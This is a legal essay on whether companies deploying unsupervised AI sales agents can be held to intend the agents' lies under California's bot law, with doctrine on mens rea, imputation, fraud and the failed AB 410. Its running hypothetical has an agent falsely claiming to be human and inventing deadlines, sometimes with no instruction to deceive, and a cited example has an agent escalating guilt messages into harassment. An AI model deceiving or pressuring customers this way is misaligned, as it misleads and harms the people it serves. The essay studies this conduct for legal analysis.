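# Imputing an AI agent's deceptive conduct to the humans who deploy it

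## The problem of deceptive messages that no human read

Imputation is the legal practice of treating one party's act, knowledge or intent as another's. Courts rely on it whenever a company is the defendant, because a company has no mind and acts only through people. If a salesman lies to a customer, a court can ask what the salesman knew and then decide whether the employer is liable for the lie. AI agents complicate this inquiry. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses its own steps and messages to pursue a goal. A business can use one to sell subscriptions with nobody watching the conversations. If the agent tells a customer something false, the customer may be the first person to know about the statement.

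This matters because some laws punish deception only when someone meant to deceive. California's "bot law", *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, prohibits selling through an undisclosed bot only if the person using it intends to mislead the customer. Lawyers call this an intent element, meaning that the statute requires proof that the defendant had a particular purpose.

The software itself cannot be that defendant. American law does not recognise an AI system as a legal person, so nobody can collect damages from it, and a court has to trace responsibility to a human or a company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, and 36 percent of them put some of the fault on the AI system. The researchers then told them that the system could bear no fault and asked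 them to divide the fault again. Blame moved to the victim or to the person who had prompted the AI, and not only to the company running it, in between 27 and 73 percent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting. The cases concerned carelessness, so the study does not show what jurors would do under a law that requires intent.

### Agents, deployers and unread messages

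The deployer is the person or company that puts an AI agent to work and sets its task. It is often a different company from the developer of the underlying model. Microsoft, for instance, ran its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. Nguyen and colleagues regard how two such companies divide losses as mostly a matter for their contract. A law about using a bot deceptively applies more naturally to the deployer, who decides what the bot is for and whom it talks to.

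*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent AI agents as they stood at the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to work with little human oversight, break a broad objective such as "make money" into its own steps, act on outside systems as well as converse, and handle vague instructions. The researchers add that words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intention. The same caution applies to saying that software "lies".

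Thirteen of the 30 products Staufer and colleagues studied were platforms on which businesses build agents for their own work. The business sets the triggers, permitted actions and limits in advance. After launch, the agent may start whenever an email arrives or a database changes. Staufer and colleagues list six products whose agents often run this way with no human involved during the task. For many of the business platforms, they could not tell whether anyone can monitor an individual run. They relied on public documents and did not test the products, so some platforms may have monitoring that the documents don't describe. They found no documented default for disclosing that the agent is an AI for 21 of the 30 products, and the business platforms generally leave this disclosure to the deployer.

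Unread conversations are not new in customer service. Jacobs (2026) writes in *Too Much, Too Little, Too Late* that quality reviewers in contact centres used to check about 2 percent of calls, a handful per worker per month. McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* puts manual review at under 5 percent of conversations, and Google Cloud, which sells review software, puts it at under 1 percent. McKinsey and Google both have an interest in making manual review look sparse, but an independent analyst's figure falls in the same range.

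When an AI agent writes a message, there is no human author whose knowledge a court can start from. A human sales worker who types a false statement knows its content, even if no supervisor ever reads it. Review software complicates the question further, because a deployer may hold a quality score for a chat that none of its employees has opened. Google Cloud, for example, offers a product that scores every conversation, including those that virtual agents conduct.

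Prosecutors have faced a similar problem with a self-driving car. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability and generative AI for practising lawyers, covers the case, in which the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The prosecutors saw no basis for charging the car company or its engineers, but they charged the backup driver, whose attention was on a streaming device. When no human reads an AI agent's messages, there is no one in the backup driver's position to charge.

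### The ladder of mental states

Whether a deployer "intended" anything depends on how the word is defined, and lawyers borrow from criminal law to define it. They call the mental state that an offence requires its mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". The usual American scale of mental states comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal statutes. California has not enacted the Code, but lawyers across the country commonly refer to its four terms.

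| Mental state | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The result is the person's conscious object | A driver steers at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that the result will follow, whether or not he wants it | A getaway driver sees a pedestrian ahead and keeps going, though he would prefer a clear road |
| Recklessness | The person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it | A driver feels his brakes failing and sets off down a steep street anyway |
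| Negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it | A driver fails to notice brakes that have been grinding for weeks |

The two drivers at the top of the table come from the U.S. Supreme Court in *Borden v. United States* (2021). Awareness separates recklessness from negligence, and the reckless driver is the one who knows about the brakes. For both recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so a moment's inattention is not enough.

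The same scale applies to a company that sells through software. The company acts with purpose if it wants customers to mistake the software for a person. It acts with knowledge if it doesn't want this but is practically certain that some customers will be fooled. It is reckless if it recognises a serious risk of this and launches anyway, and negligent if nobody thought about the risk but somebody plainly should have.

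Under the *Model Penal Code*, proof of purpose also satisfies an offence that requires recklessness, but proof of recklessness does not establish purpose. The Code treats "with intent" as meaning "purposely", so an intent element requires the most culpable mental state. Whether a less culpable state is enough depends on the statute, sometimes on a single word. *Borden* concerned a longer prison sentence for people whose past crimes involved force "against the person of another". The U.S. Supreme Court held that a reckless assault did not count. Four justices reasoned that "against" implies a target and that reckless conduct has none, and a fifth reached the same result on somewhat different grounds.

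The law also distinguishes general intent from specific intent, and this distinction is separate from the ladder. The standard Californian account is in the California Supreme Court's *People v. Hood* (1969), in which a drunken man had shot a police officer in the legs during a struggle. Where the definition of a crime describes only an act, the prosecution has to show that the defendant meant to do that act, which is general intent. A crime requires specific intent if its definition adds a further act or consequence that the defendant must have intended. Assault with intent to murder is such a crime, so the jury had to consider whether Hood was too drunk to have formed the intent to kill.

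The distinction arose as a compromise over how to treat drunken offenders. The California Supreme Court called its two terms "notoriously difficult" to define and apply, and noted that several textbook writers wanted to abandon them. The distinction is still useful for AI agents. Almost any deployer intends to use a bot, which is an intention to do an act. Intending the bot to mislead someone is an intention to achieve a further result, and a deployer can have the first intention without the second.

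Scienter is the guilty knowledge or intent that fraud and similar claims require. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), a securities case, the U.S. Supreme Court defined it as an "intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". That sounds like a specific intent to mislead, but lower courts have read it more loosely. According to the commentary in *Securities—Knowingly and Recklessly*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, *Ernst* ruled out only negligence. "Deliberate recklessness" is enough, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care by a defendant who knew of the danger of misleading people, or must have known because it was so obvious. The Ninth Circuit treats this as stricter than plain recklessness, since it must reflect some conscious misconduct. Still, a deployer who deliberately ignored an obvious danger could have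 scienter without specifically intending to mislead anyone. A case that would succeed under securities law may therefore fail under a statute that requires specific intent.

### Own fault and borrowed fault

A court can hold a company liable for what happens in its business either by finding fault in the company's own conduct or by charging it with somebody else's fault. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability*, a chapter from a course on tort law, treats a careless policy set by officers or bad training by supervisors as the company's own fault. In the second kind of case, the fault lies with an ordinary worker, who may even have broken company rules. The line is a little artificial, because a company's "own" policy is also the work of people, but the two kinds of claim need different evidence.

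The California Supreme Court's *Diaz v. Carcamo* (2011) involved both kinds of claim against an employer. A car clipped a truck while overtaking it, flew over the central divider and hit Dawn Diaz's SUV. Diaz sued both drivers and the trucking company, Sugar Transport. One claim against the company rested on vicarious liability, which is liability for another person's wrong without fault of one's own. Under this rule, an employer must pay for an employee's negligence at work, however careful the employer has been. The other claim was that the company itself was negligent in hiring and keeping the truck driver, who had a poor work record and two earlier accidents. The jury assigned 20 percent of the fault to the truck driver and a separate 35 percent to the company.

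The California Supreme Court reversed the judgment. The company had offered to accept vicarious liability for its driver, and the court held that once an employer does so, its share of the fault cannot exceed the driver's. The court added that if the driver had done nothing wrong, the company's share would have been zero, even if it had knowingly hired a habitually careless man. It excluded cases where the employer is independently negligent, such as by supplying a defective vehicle.

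A court can impute fault to one party only if another party was at fault. This condition is usually easy to meet when the other party is a human driver or salesman, but an AI agent that writes a deceptive message has no legally recognised fault or state of mind for a court to impute to the people who deployed it.

The word "agent" means different things in law and in the software industry, which makes the difficulty easy to overlook. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, defines an agent as someone who consents to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control, such as a sales clerk. "AI agent" is a software industry term, and calling software an agent does not determine its legal position.

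### A running example

A hypothetical company sells subscriptions online through an AI agent, which holds 100,000 chats with Californians in one month. In 5,000 of the chats, the customer asks whether the agent is human. The agent falsely says yes in 600 of those, and in 200 of the 600 it also falsely says that the offer is about to expire. No employee reads any of the chats.

The seller's preparations could have taken any of four forms:

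- (A) The seller told the agent to deny being a bot.
- (B) The seller gave the agent a human name and photograph, and no instruction on how to answer the question.
- (C) The seller told the agent only to maximise sales.
- (D) The seller told the agent to disclose that it is a bot, but tests before the launch had shown that it sometimes lied about this.

The four variants use the same numbers and differ only in the seller's instructions and knowledge. Using the same numbers is slightly unrealistic, since an agent instructed as in (A) would presumably deny being a bot in far more than 600 of 5,000 chats. The 600 customers received a false statement about who was talking to them. The 200 also received a false statement about the offer itself, and a statute may treat the two falsehoods differently.

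Variant (C) is plausible because agents sometimes deceive people without being told to. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents to the people behind them, contains a similar hypothetical. A business tells its agent to reduce cancellations. The agent discovers that guilt-laden messages keep customers from leaving, and it escalates until the messages amount to harassment. The paper classes this as unintentional harm because the operator never sought it, but leaves open whether the operator should bear responsibility.

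Only 0.6 percent of all chats contain the claim to be human and 0.2 percent the invented deadline, but these false statements would not be hard to find. A supervisor who checked a random 2 percent of the chats, as contact centres used to do with calls, would read 2,000 of them and could expect to find about twelve false claims to be human and four invented deadlines.

A lawyer could try to connect those 600 chats to the seller's state of mind in several ways. The seller might already have intended to deceive when it set up the agent. Agency law might attribute someone else's state of mind to the seller. The seller might have been reckless, or willfully blind, meaning it believed the deception was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Under the doctrine of collective knowledge, a court might combine what separate employees knew. Scholars have also proposed new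 standards of fault for harms caused by AI, and some legislatures have passed laws that don't require intent.

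## What California's bot law requires the deployer to intend

Each of these arguments has to end in proof of the particular intent that section 17941 describes, and that intent is narrower than a wish to mislead customers. The California Legislature put the whole prohibition into one long sentence. Taken apart, it requires a plaintiff to show that:

- a person used a bot to communicate with somebody in California online;
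- that person intended to mislead the other about the bot's artificial identity;
- the purpose of misleading them was to deceive them knowingly about the content of the communication;
- the purpose of deceiving them was to bring about a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

A further sentence frees the deployer from liability under the section if it discloses that the bot is a bot.

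### Persons and bots

The neighbouring section 17940 defines the terms. CalMatters' *SB 1001* (2018), a record of the bill's drafts and official analyses, reproduces the enacted wording. A "person" can be a human being, a corporation, a partnership, a trust, a government agency "or other legal entity", so the company selling subscriptions can be the defendant. A "bot" is "an automated online account" for which "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are "not the result of a person".

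Under this definition, an account whose messages a person writes is not a bot, so the legislature cannot have meant that a deployer must write the deceptive message to be liable. A seller has no defence in the fact that no employee wrote the 600 false answers, because that fact brings its software under the law.

The law's definitions of "bot" and "person" fit together awkwardly. A corporation is a "person", so if a court treated every message as the company's own act, the messages would arguably be "the result of a person" and the account would fall outside the law. That reading would leave the law with nothing to cover, because somebody always sets a bot running. It makes more sense to read "result" as referring to who composed the individual posts. Still, the possibility of the first reading gives a plaintiff a reason to argue about what the company intended in using the bot rather than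 claim that the company wrote the messages.

Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy division of Consumer Reports, opposed the bill partly because of this definition. It believed that people ran most fraudulent accounts with some help from automation, for example by operating 100 accounts as a full-time job. The bill appeared to cover only purely automated systems, such as Google's Duplex. That was a serious gap in a law about fake social media accounts, but an AI agent that holds its own conversations fits the definition well.

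The word "account" may not describe a chat window on a company's website. The word "online" is clearer, since it covers any public-facing website or application. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group that fought the early drafts, later described the enacted law as limited to platforms with at least 10 million monthly American visitors (EFF 2018). That threshold is in the definition of "online platform", a term that the prohibition does not use, so a small seller's own website is covered.

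### Why a lie about identity may not be enough

Under section 17941, the deployer must intend to mislead people about the bot's identity in order to deceive them about the content, and to deceive them about the content in order to make a sale. The Assembly's floor analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, restates the prohibition in the same way and ties it to "commercial and political fraud". DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) similarly describes a specific intent to mislead plus an intent to do so for a particular purpose and result, and warns that these facts "may often be hard to prove".

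In the running example, the agent falsely told 400 of the 600 deceived customers that it was human but told them nothing false about the offer. On the more natural reading of the law, those 400 chats do not show a violation by themselves. A plaintiff could argue that "I am human" is part of the content of the communication. Ordinary English allows that reading, but the words about content would then add almost nothing, because every bot that claimed to be human would satisfy both requirements. Courts usually try to avoid such readings.

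The agent also falsely told the other 200 customers that the offer was about to expire. These chats are closer to what the legislature described, but the plaintiff still needs evidence that the seller wanted customers to take the agent for a human so that they would believe claims like this one. An invented deadline can hurry a customer along even when the customer knows that it comes from a bot, so the connection between the two lies has to be inferred. The connection is obvious when a bot claims to have used the product for years, because the bot is using its false identity to deceive the customer about the product.

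The section also concerns what the deployer was trying to do, and it doesn't require the attempt to succeed. A seller that gave its bot a human face so that customers would trust made-up discounts could violate the law in a chat where the customer never asked about the bot's identity. Strictly, then, the 600 and the 200 are evidence of the seller's intent, not the violations themselves. But if the seller had no such purpose, no number of false messages will prove a violation.

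Even in variant (A), a plaintiff would need more than the seller's instruction to deny being a bot. That instruction is strong evidence that the seller intended to mislead customers about the agent's identity. But the seller gave no instruction about deadlines, so the plaintiff would have to find other evidence that the seller meant to deceive customers about the offer.

The final purpose, a sale, is easy to establish when the agent sells subscriptions. It might be harder to establish when the agent only persuades existing customers not to cancel, since the deployer could argue that keeping a customer is not a purchase or sale.

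### Disclosure as a complete answer

A deployer that discloses that it is using a bot is not liable under section 17941, whatever its motives. The disclosure must be "clear, conspicuous, and reasonably designed to inform" the people who deal with the bot. Early drafts included specific instructions, such as larger or contrasting type and, for video, at least four seconds on screen. The legislature removed these in June 2018, and an Assembly committee instead referred businesses to the Federal Trade Commission's guidance on online advertising, whose factors include whether a reader can avoid the notice and whether other parts of the advertisement distract from it. Disclosure does not protect a deployer from liability under other fraud laws, as the floor analysis noted.

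A bot can be labeled as an AI and still deny being one. CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025), a similar record for a later bill, includes a Senate analysis that quotes *WIRED*'s tests of Meta chatbots, which had celebrities' pictures with the words "AI by Meta" under each one. When a reporter asked the character based on the chef Roy Choi whether it was an AI, it answered that it was "the real deal". The bot law's text supports either side in a dispute over such a label. The deployer would argue that the label is sufficient disclosure, and a plaintiff would answer that a label is not reasonably designed to inform people if the bot contradicts it whenever they ask.

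Variant (D) is different because the seller relied on the agent itself to disclose. In the 600 chats the agent did the opposite, so those customers received no disclosure unless it had made one earlier in the conversation. The seller could argue that its instruction was reasonably designed to inform them, but the section protects a person only if they actually disclose, and the test results make the design look less reasonable. Even without this defence, the seller would not be liable unless the plaintiff proved intent, and the instruction to disclose is good evidence that the seller did not want to mislead anyone.

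### What the wording leaves open

Section 17941 does not specify when the deployer must have the intent. It ties the intent to the use of a bot, which suggests that the relevant time is when the deployer decides to put the agent to work. The definition of a bot supports this reading because it covers accounts whose messages no human produces, and the law would hardly ever apply to them if it required a fresh human intent behind each message. However, the phrases "the other person" and "the communication" are singular, which suggests that a court should examine one conversation at a time. A court could partly reconcile the two readings by treating use as continuing for as long as the deployer leaves the agent running. A seller that discovered the false answers in the second week, and kept the agent running because they helped sales, could then acquire the intent at that point.

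The words "the other person" raise a related doubt, because the seller has no particular customer in mind when it launches the agent. The drafting history suggests that an intent to mislead whoever opens the chat should be enough. Until June 2018 the bill referred to bots that communicate with "natural persons". According to the floor analysis, the legislature changed this to "another person" because bots can defraud businesses as well as consumers, which has nothing to do with identifying victims. Requiring a known victim would also exclude the mass political bots that prompted the bill.

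A court is less likely to accept a mental state below purpose. "Intent to mislead", "for the purpose of" and "in order to" all describe aims. The legislature also had a looser standard available in California's false advertising law, section 17500 of the same code, which covers a seller who knows that a statement is untrue or who would know it "by the exercise of reasonable care". The floor analysis of the bot bill quoted and emphasised that standard, but the bill did not adopt it. A seller that was careless, or that recognised a risk of deception and launched the bot anyway, would probably fall outside section 17941 unless other evidence showed that it wanted the deception.

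The law still requires purpose, even though it uses the word "knowingly". That word describes the deception the deployer aims at, so the deployer must apparently also know that what it wants customers to believe is false. This knowledge is harder to prove when nobody has read the messages. Courts sometimes accept willful blindness as proof of knowledge, but it would not prove purpose.

### Why the legislature included an intent element

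In March 2018, Senator Robert Hertzberg turned SB 1001, until then an unrelated bill, into a bot law. The first version of the bot law already covered only people who acted "with the intention of misleading". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018), a staff analysis for an April hearing, said that these words kept the bill "fairly narrow" but needed to be clearer.

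Hertzberg agreed to an amendment that would have required courts to presume an intent to mislead unless the person using the bot disclosed the bot. This would have removed most of the difficulty over unread messages, because a plaintiff suing the seller in variants (A), (B) or (C) could have relied on the lack of disclosure, without evidence of what anyone at the company was thinking.

The presumption lasted about a month. On May 21, EFF wrote to Hertzberg that the bill was an "across the board bot-labeling mandate" and would violate the First Amendment. The bill required intent at the time, but it presumed intent for everyone who didn't disclose their bots, which came close to requiring a label on every bot. EFF objected that bots write poetry, satire and political commentary, and that some artists' work depends on leaving people unsure whether an account is human. A mandatory label changes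 what such a speaker is saying, and enforcing it could unmask people who wish to stay anonymous. EFF argued that a court would require the law to be narrowly tailored to a significant government interest, and that this bill was not.

An amendment four days later reversed the presumption, so that disclosure would count in the deployer's favour and silence would no longer count against it. The draft of June 21, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), dropped the presumption and inserted the chain of purposes that is now law. According to the floor analysis, speech connected with commercial fraud has less constitutional protection, so the narrower bill was "more likely to survive a challenge in the courts". A last amendment in August changed the definition of a bot from an automated account "designed to mimic or behave like" a person's to the present test of whether a person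 produced the posts. This removed a phrase that would have directed attention to the deployer's design choices. EFF welcomed the enacted law as a "crucial victory".

This history is a problem for plaintiffs. A court would be reluctant to infer intent from silence alone, because the legislature considered that rule and removed it. Reading the intent element loosely would also revive the free-speech objection that the element was meant to answer. A court could still infer intent from stronger evidence, such as instructions or a persona.

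The legislature was also thinking mainly of a different kind of defendant. The analyses dwell on Devumi, a company that sold Twitter followers from a stock of about 3.5 million automated accounts, at least 55,000 of which used details of real people. An intent to mislead can be found in such a business without a theory of imputation. Two Assembly committee analyses did mention customers who mistake a support chatbot for an employee, so the legislature partly foresaw commercial chatbots, but none of the analyses discussed software that might decide for itself to lie.

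### Enforcement and proof

The bot law has no enforcement clause, so plaintiffs have to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to act against any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, those who may sue under it are the Attorney General, district attorneys, certain county and city lawyers, and private persons who have lost money or property because of the practice. A customer who bought a subscription after being lied to might qualify, but one who bought nothing probably would not.

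According to *Siri, Who Are You* (2018), a guide to the statute by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, government lawyers can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while private plaintiffs may try for an injunction or the return of their money. Swartz (2019) argues that customers cannot sue directly under the bot law, because there is no sign of private suits in its legislative history. The only enforcer mentioned there is the state's Department of Justice, in an estimate that enforcement would cost the department tens of thousands of dollars. Stricke, in *People v. Robots*, suggests combining the Unfair Competition Law with the ordinary tort of deceit, and expects commercial cases to be the most promising.

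The maximum penalty here depends on when intent must exist, which is uncertain. It would be $500,000 if each of the 200 chats with both lies were a violation, $1.5 million if all 600 chats counted, and $2,500 if the only violation were the decision to deploy the agent.

These are civil cases, and the bot law sets no special standard of proof, so California's default civil standard, a preponderance of the evidence, applies. The plaintiff must show that each element, including every one of the linked purposes, is more likely true than not, and can do so with circumstantial evidence. This standard is much easier to meet than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The deployer would presumably have to prove disclosure, since that is a defence.

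Courts appear to have given little guidance on the intent element. DLA Piper's January 2026 survey and the legislature's 2025 analyses of a bill to amend the law describe the element without citing any decision on it, though an unreported trial court ruling could exist. The readings above therefore rest on the law's text and history.

### The attempt to add a duty without intent

Assembly Member Wilson introduced the amending bill, AB 410, in February 2025. Its first draft deleted the intent words from section 17941 and made it unlawful to use an undisclosed bot. In late March, Wilson restored the intent words and added a separate list of duties. The final draft, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), would have kept the existing prohibition and added a new rule for anyone who uses a bot "to autonomously communicate with another". That person would have had to ensure that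 the bot disclosed what it was at the start, answered truthfully if asked, and did not try to mislead anyone about its identity. Public lawyers could have sought $1,000 per violation.

In the running example, each of the 600 false answers would have breached the duty to answer truthfully, whatever the seller intended and whether or not the agent also lied about the offer. The bill would also have covered any automated "account or application", which would have settled the doubt about chat windows.

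If nobody reads a bot's chats, the deployer's intent is harder to prove under section 17941, but the word "autonomously" in AB 410 would have brought that deployer within the new duty. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) reports that Wilson agreed to exempt bots "with some form of human oversight", following an earlier law on AI-written messages to patients that a health professional reviews. The bill did not define how much oversight was enough, so a seller whose staff checked 2 percent of its chats might have claimed the exemption.

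EFF again argued that a general labelling duty would violate the First Amendment. The committee's staff thought this debatable because generative AI had changed the facts since 2018. A traditional program delivers a message its programmer chose, but nobody chooses a generative model's individual sentences, so restricting them may not restrict any human's speech. The staff cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which she suggested that such technology may weaken the connection between a system's output and a person's free speech rights. This reasoning does more to support a law without an intent element than to help a plaintiff under the present law, because if the agent's sentences are too remote from the deployer to count as the deployer's speech, they are also weaker evidence of what the deployer intended.

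AB 410 passed the Assembly by 77 votes to 2 and the Senate Judiciary Committee by 13 to 0, and Microsoft was among its supporters. The Senate Appropriations Committee then stopped the bill by holding it in committee on August 29, 2025. AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, still listed the bill as proposed in a copy from April 2026.

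## Intent formed when the agent is set up

Since AB 410 failed, a plaintiff in California still has to prove the seller's intent. The most direct argument is that the seller formed that intent when it set the agent up. If somebody at the company configured the agent in order to deceive customers, then on this view the software carried out the seller's intent in hundreds of chats, even though nobody read them.

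### One plan and many victims

Fraud law has long accepted this kind of argument. A person commits federal wire fraud by devising a "scheme or artifice to defraud" and using electronic communications to carry it out. Mail fraud is the older equivalent for schemes that use the post. Prosecutors have to prove an intent to defraud, but the intent attaches to the scheme as a whole, so a man who posts ten thousand letters offering shares in an imaginary gold mine can be guilty without knowing who opens them.

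He need not send the letters himself, either. In *Schmuck v. United States* (1989), a Wisconsin car distributor rolled back the odometers of used cars and sold them to unsuspecting dealers, who resold them and mailed the title forms to the state. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the distributor's mail fraud convictions by five votes to four. The dissenters objected to counting the title forms as part of the fraud, but did not object that he was a stranger to the final buyers.

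The California Supreme Court took the same approach to intent to kill in *People v. Stone* (2009), holding that someone who fires into a group, meaning to kill one of its members, can be guilty of attempted murder without having chosen which one. A rule that required knowledge of each victim would favour people who deceive or endanger the most strangers at once.

Federal fraud law would not automatically cover the 400 customers in the running example who heard only the lie about identity. In *United States v. Regent Office Supply* (1970), stationery salesmen got past secretaries by pretending that a friend had referred them. The federal appeals court in Manhattan found no mail fraud, because the salesmen were honest about the goods and the prices. Other courts are stricter. Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* reports on an August 2025 appeal in which three former JPMorgan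 traders argued that their sham orders had not misrepresented an "essential element of the bargain". The federal appeals court in Chicago rejected the argument.

### Acting through something that does not know

Criminal law has also long held people responsible for carrying out a plan through someone unaware of it. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and called it medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, where a five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges held that the mother was guilty of murder, although events had not followed her plan. The *Model Penal Code* has a modern version of the rule, under which a person is accountable for conduct that he causes an "innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in.

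An AI agent is not a person, so a court would more naturally treat it as a tool, like a recorded telephone message. Either way, the false statement counts as the seller's own act. But the rule does not supply a state of mind. The mother was a murderer because she wanted the baby dead. If she had honestly believed the laudanum was medicine, the child's innocent act would not have made her a murderer. Under section 17941 a plaintiff hardly needs the rule, since the prohibited act is using a bot and the seller plainly does that, but the plaintiff must still prove the purpose.

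An automated trading case shows how a plaintiff can find the purpose in the software's design. Michael Coscia commissioned a program that placed small and large orders at the same time on opposite sides of the commodities market. The large orders created a false impression of supply and demand. According to Justia's summary of the appeal, *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the law against "spoofing" prohibits bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. The program canceled orders faster than Coscia could have, so he did not decide on each cancellation as it came up. The court still affirmed his conviction and 36-month sentence.

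The evidence of Coscia's intent came from his program's rules, its results and the man who wrote it. The law firm Perkins Coie says the program cancelled the large orders when some time had passed, when the small orders had gone through, or when any one of the large orders had. The appeals court thought these settings "clearly indicate an intent to cancel". Coscia completed only 0.08 percent of his large orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. According to Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, the programmer testified that Coscia had wanted something that would act "like a decoy".

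Coscia's position is close to that of a seller who writes deception into an agent's instructions. It is much further from variant (C), because Coscia chose every rule his program followed, whereas an AI agent with a sales target works out its own tactics.

### "Deny it if asked"

The instruction in variant (A) takes effect only when a customer asks whether the agent is a bot, and in 95,000 of the 100,000 chats nobody did. Lawyers call this conditional intent, and the *Model Penal Code* treats a conditional purpose as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. For example, someone who enters a house planning to take a watch only if it is his own does not intend to steal. Similarly, a seller might tell its agent to play a human character only for customers who already know that it is a bot and ask for the game. That condition removes the deception, whereas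 "Deny it if asked" directs the lie at the customers who want to know.

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted conditional intent in *Holloway v. United States* (1999), a prosecution for carjacking "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". The robbers wanted the cars, but one testified that he would have used his gun if a driver had given him a hard time. Seven justices thought this was enough. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that people do not ordinarily say they "intend" something they hope will prove unnecessary. The seller in (A) could use his argument and say it would have preferred that nobody ask. The argument is weak for a company that expects tens of thousands of chats, because some customers are bound to ask.

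In variant (A), the seller intended from the day of the launch to mislead customers about the bot's identity. Taken literally, that intent covered all 100,000 customers, because the agent would have lied to any of them who asked. If every chat were a violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million. A court would probably be reluctant to count customers who never asked, and the plaintiff would still have to connect the denial to a deception about the offer. A second instruction could provide that connection, such as one telling the agent to say that the offer ends tonight when it does not.

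### Lies the seller expects but does not want

In variant (D) the seller wanted its agent to disclose but knew from tests that it sometimes would not. When a person foresees an unwanted result as practically certain, lawyers call it oblique intent, and the *Model Penal Code* calls it "knowledge". To distinguish this from purpose, the legal philosopher Antony Duff proposed asking whether the person would regard the plan as a failure if the result did not occur. If the agent told every customer the truth, the seller in (D) would be relieved, while the seller in (A) would report a fault.

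Some courts use a broader definition of intent. In *People v. Smith* (2005), the California Supreme Court described the intent to kill as either wanting a death or knowing to a substantial certainty that one will follow. A plaintiff could argue for the same reading of "intent to mislead" in section 17941. The argument would probably fail, because the section's later phrases, "for the purpose of" and "in order to", are hard to read as covering an unwanted side effect.

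Scale also poses a puzzle, because almost any known risk becomes a practical certainty if the agent holds enough conversations. Suppose the tests in (D) had shown a false answer once in every thousand times someone asked. The risk to any one customer would be small, but if 5,000 customers asked, and each answer was independent of the others, the chance of at least one false answer would be above 99 percent.

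It would be odd if this arithmetic made every large deployer an intentional deceiver. A construction company that builds enough bridges can be practically certain that a worker will eventually die, but nobody calls it a murderer. The seller in (D) is probably better seen as practically certain that the agent will lie to somebody but aware only of a risk that it will lie to any particular customer, and knowing of a risk is not enough by itself to show purpose.

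### Inferring intent from what happened

Defendants rarely admit to a purpose, so courts infer it. One traditional inference is that people intend the natural consequences of what they do. In a criminal trial, jurors may draw this inference but can't be required to. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a murder case, the judge told jurors that "the law presumes" that people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the jurors might have thought that they had to find intent, or that Sandstrom had to disprove it. The Constitution puts the whole burden of proving intent on the prosecution.

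The bot law is civil, and California law is more favorable to plaintiffs in civil cases. Under section 665 of the state's Evidence Code, a person is presumed to intend the ordinary consequences of a voluntary act, and the defendant has to prove otherwise. The exception for specific intent in criminal cases does not apply to a civil suit under the Unfair Competition Law.

A plaintiff could try this presumption against the seller. In variant (A) it adds little, since the instruction would be expected to produce false denials. In variant (C) the parties would argue over what counts as ordinary, because the agent lied to 12 percent of the customers who asked but only 0.6 percent of all customers. The seller would also point out that the legislature removed a presumption of intent from the bot bill in 2018. That history does not settle the matter, because the removed presumption was based on silence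 rather than consequences. Even if the plaintiff won this argument, the presumption would cover the fact that customers were mistaken about the bot, but would do much less to establish why the seller wanted them to be mistaken.

### An instruction to maximise sales

Variant (C) is the hard case because the seller's only instruction involves no deception. The seller wanted sales, and the agent sometimes made them by lying. But wanting an end is different from wanting every means someone else might choose. A father who tells his son to get good marks does not intend him to cheat, even if the son cheats and the father is delighted with the results.

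The innocent-instrument rule does not help here, because Coscia, the odometer man and the mother in *Michael* all wanted the deception or death their instruments brought about. The seller's request in (C) also did not require lies, since the agent made no claim to be human in 99,400 of its chats.

Slightly different wording could change the answer. "Maximise sales, whatever it takes" might be a conditional instruction to lie when lying sells, or it might be ordinary office exaggeration. A court would want to know how whoever wrote it understood it. On the bare facts of (C), though, an argument from intent at setup fails. The plaintiff needs evidence that somebody at the company saw deception as a way to make sales and chose it.

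### Where a plaintiff would look for purpose

The first place to look for intent is the system prompt, the standing text that the deployer writes and the model receives before every conversation. An order to deny being a bot is the clearest evidence of intent to deceive. "Never mention that you are an AI" is weaker evidence, because the agent could obey by changing the subject, but it suggests a wish to conceal. Earlier drafts may reveal more than the final version. For example, a plaintiff will want to know why someone deleted the line "tell customers you are an AI" a week before the launch.

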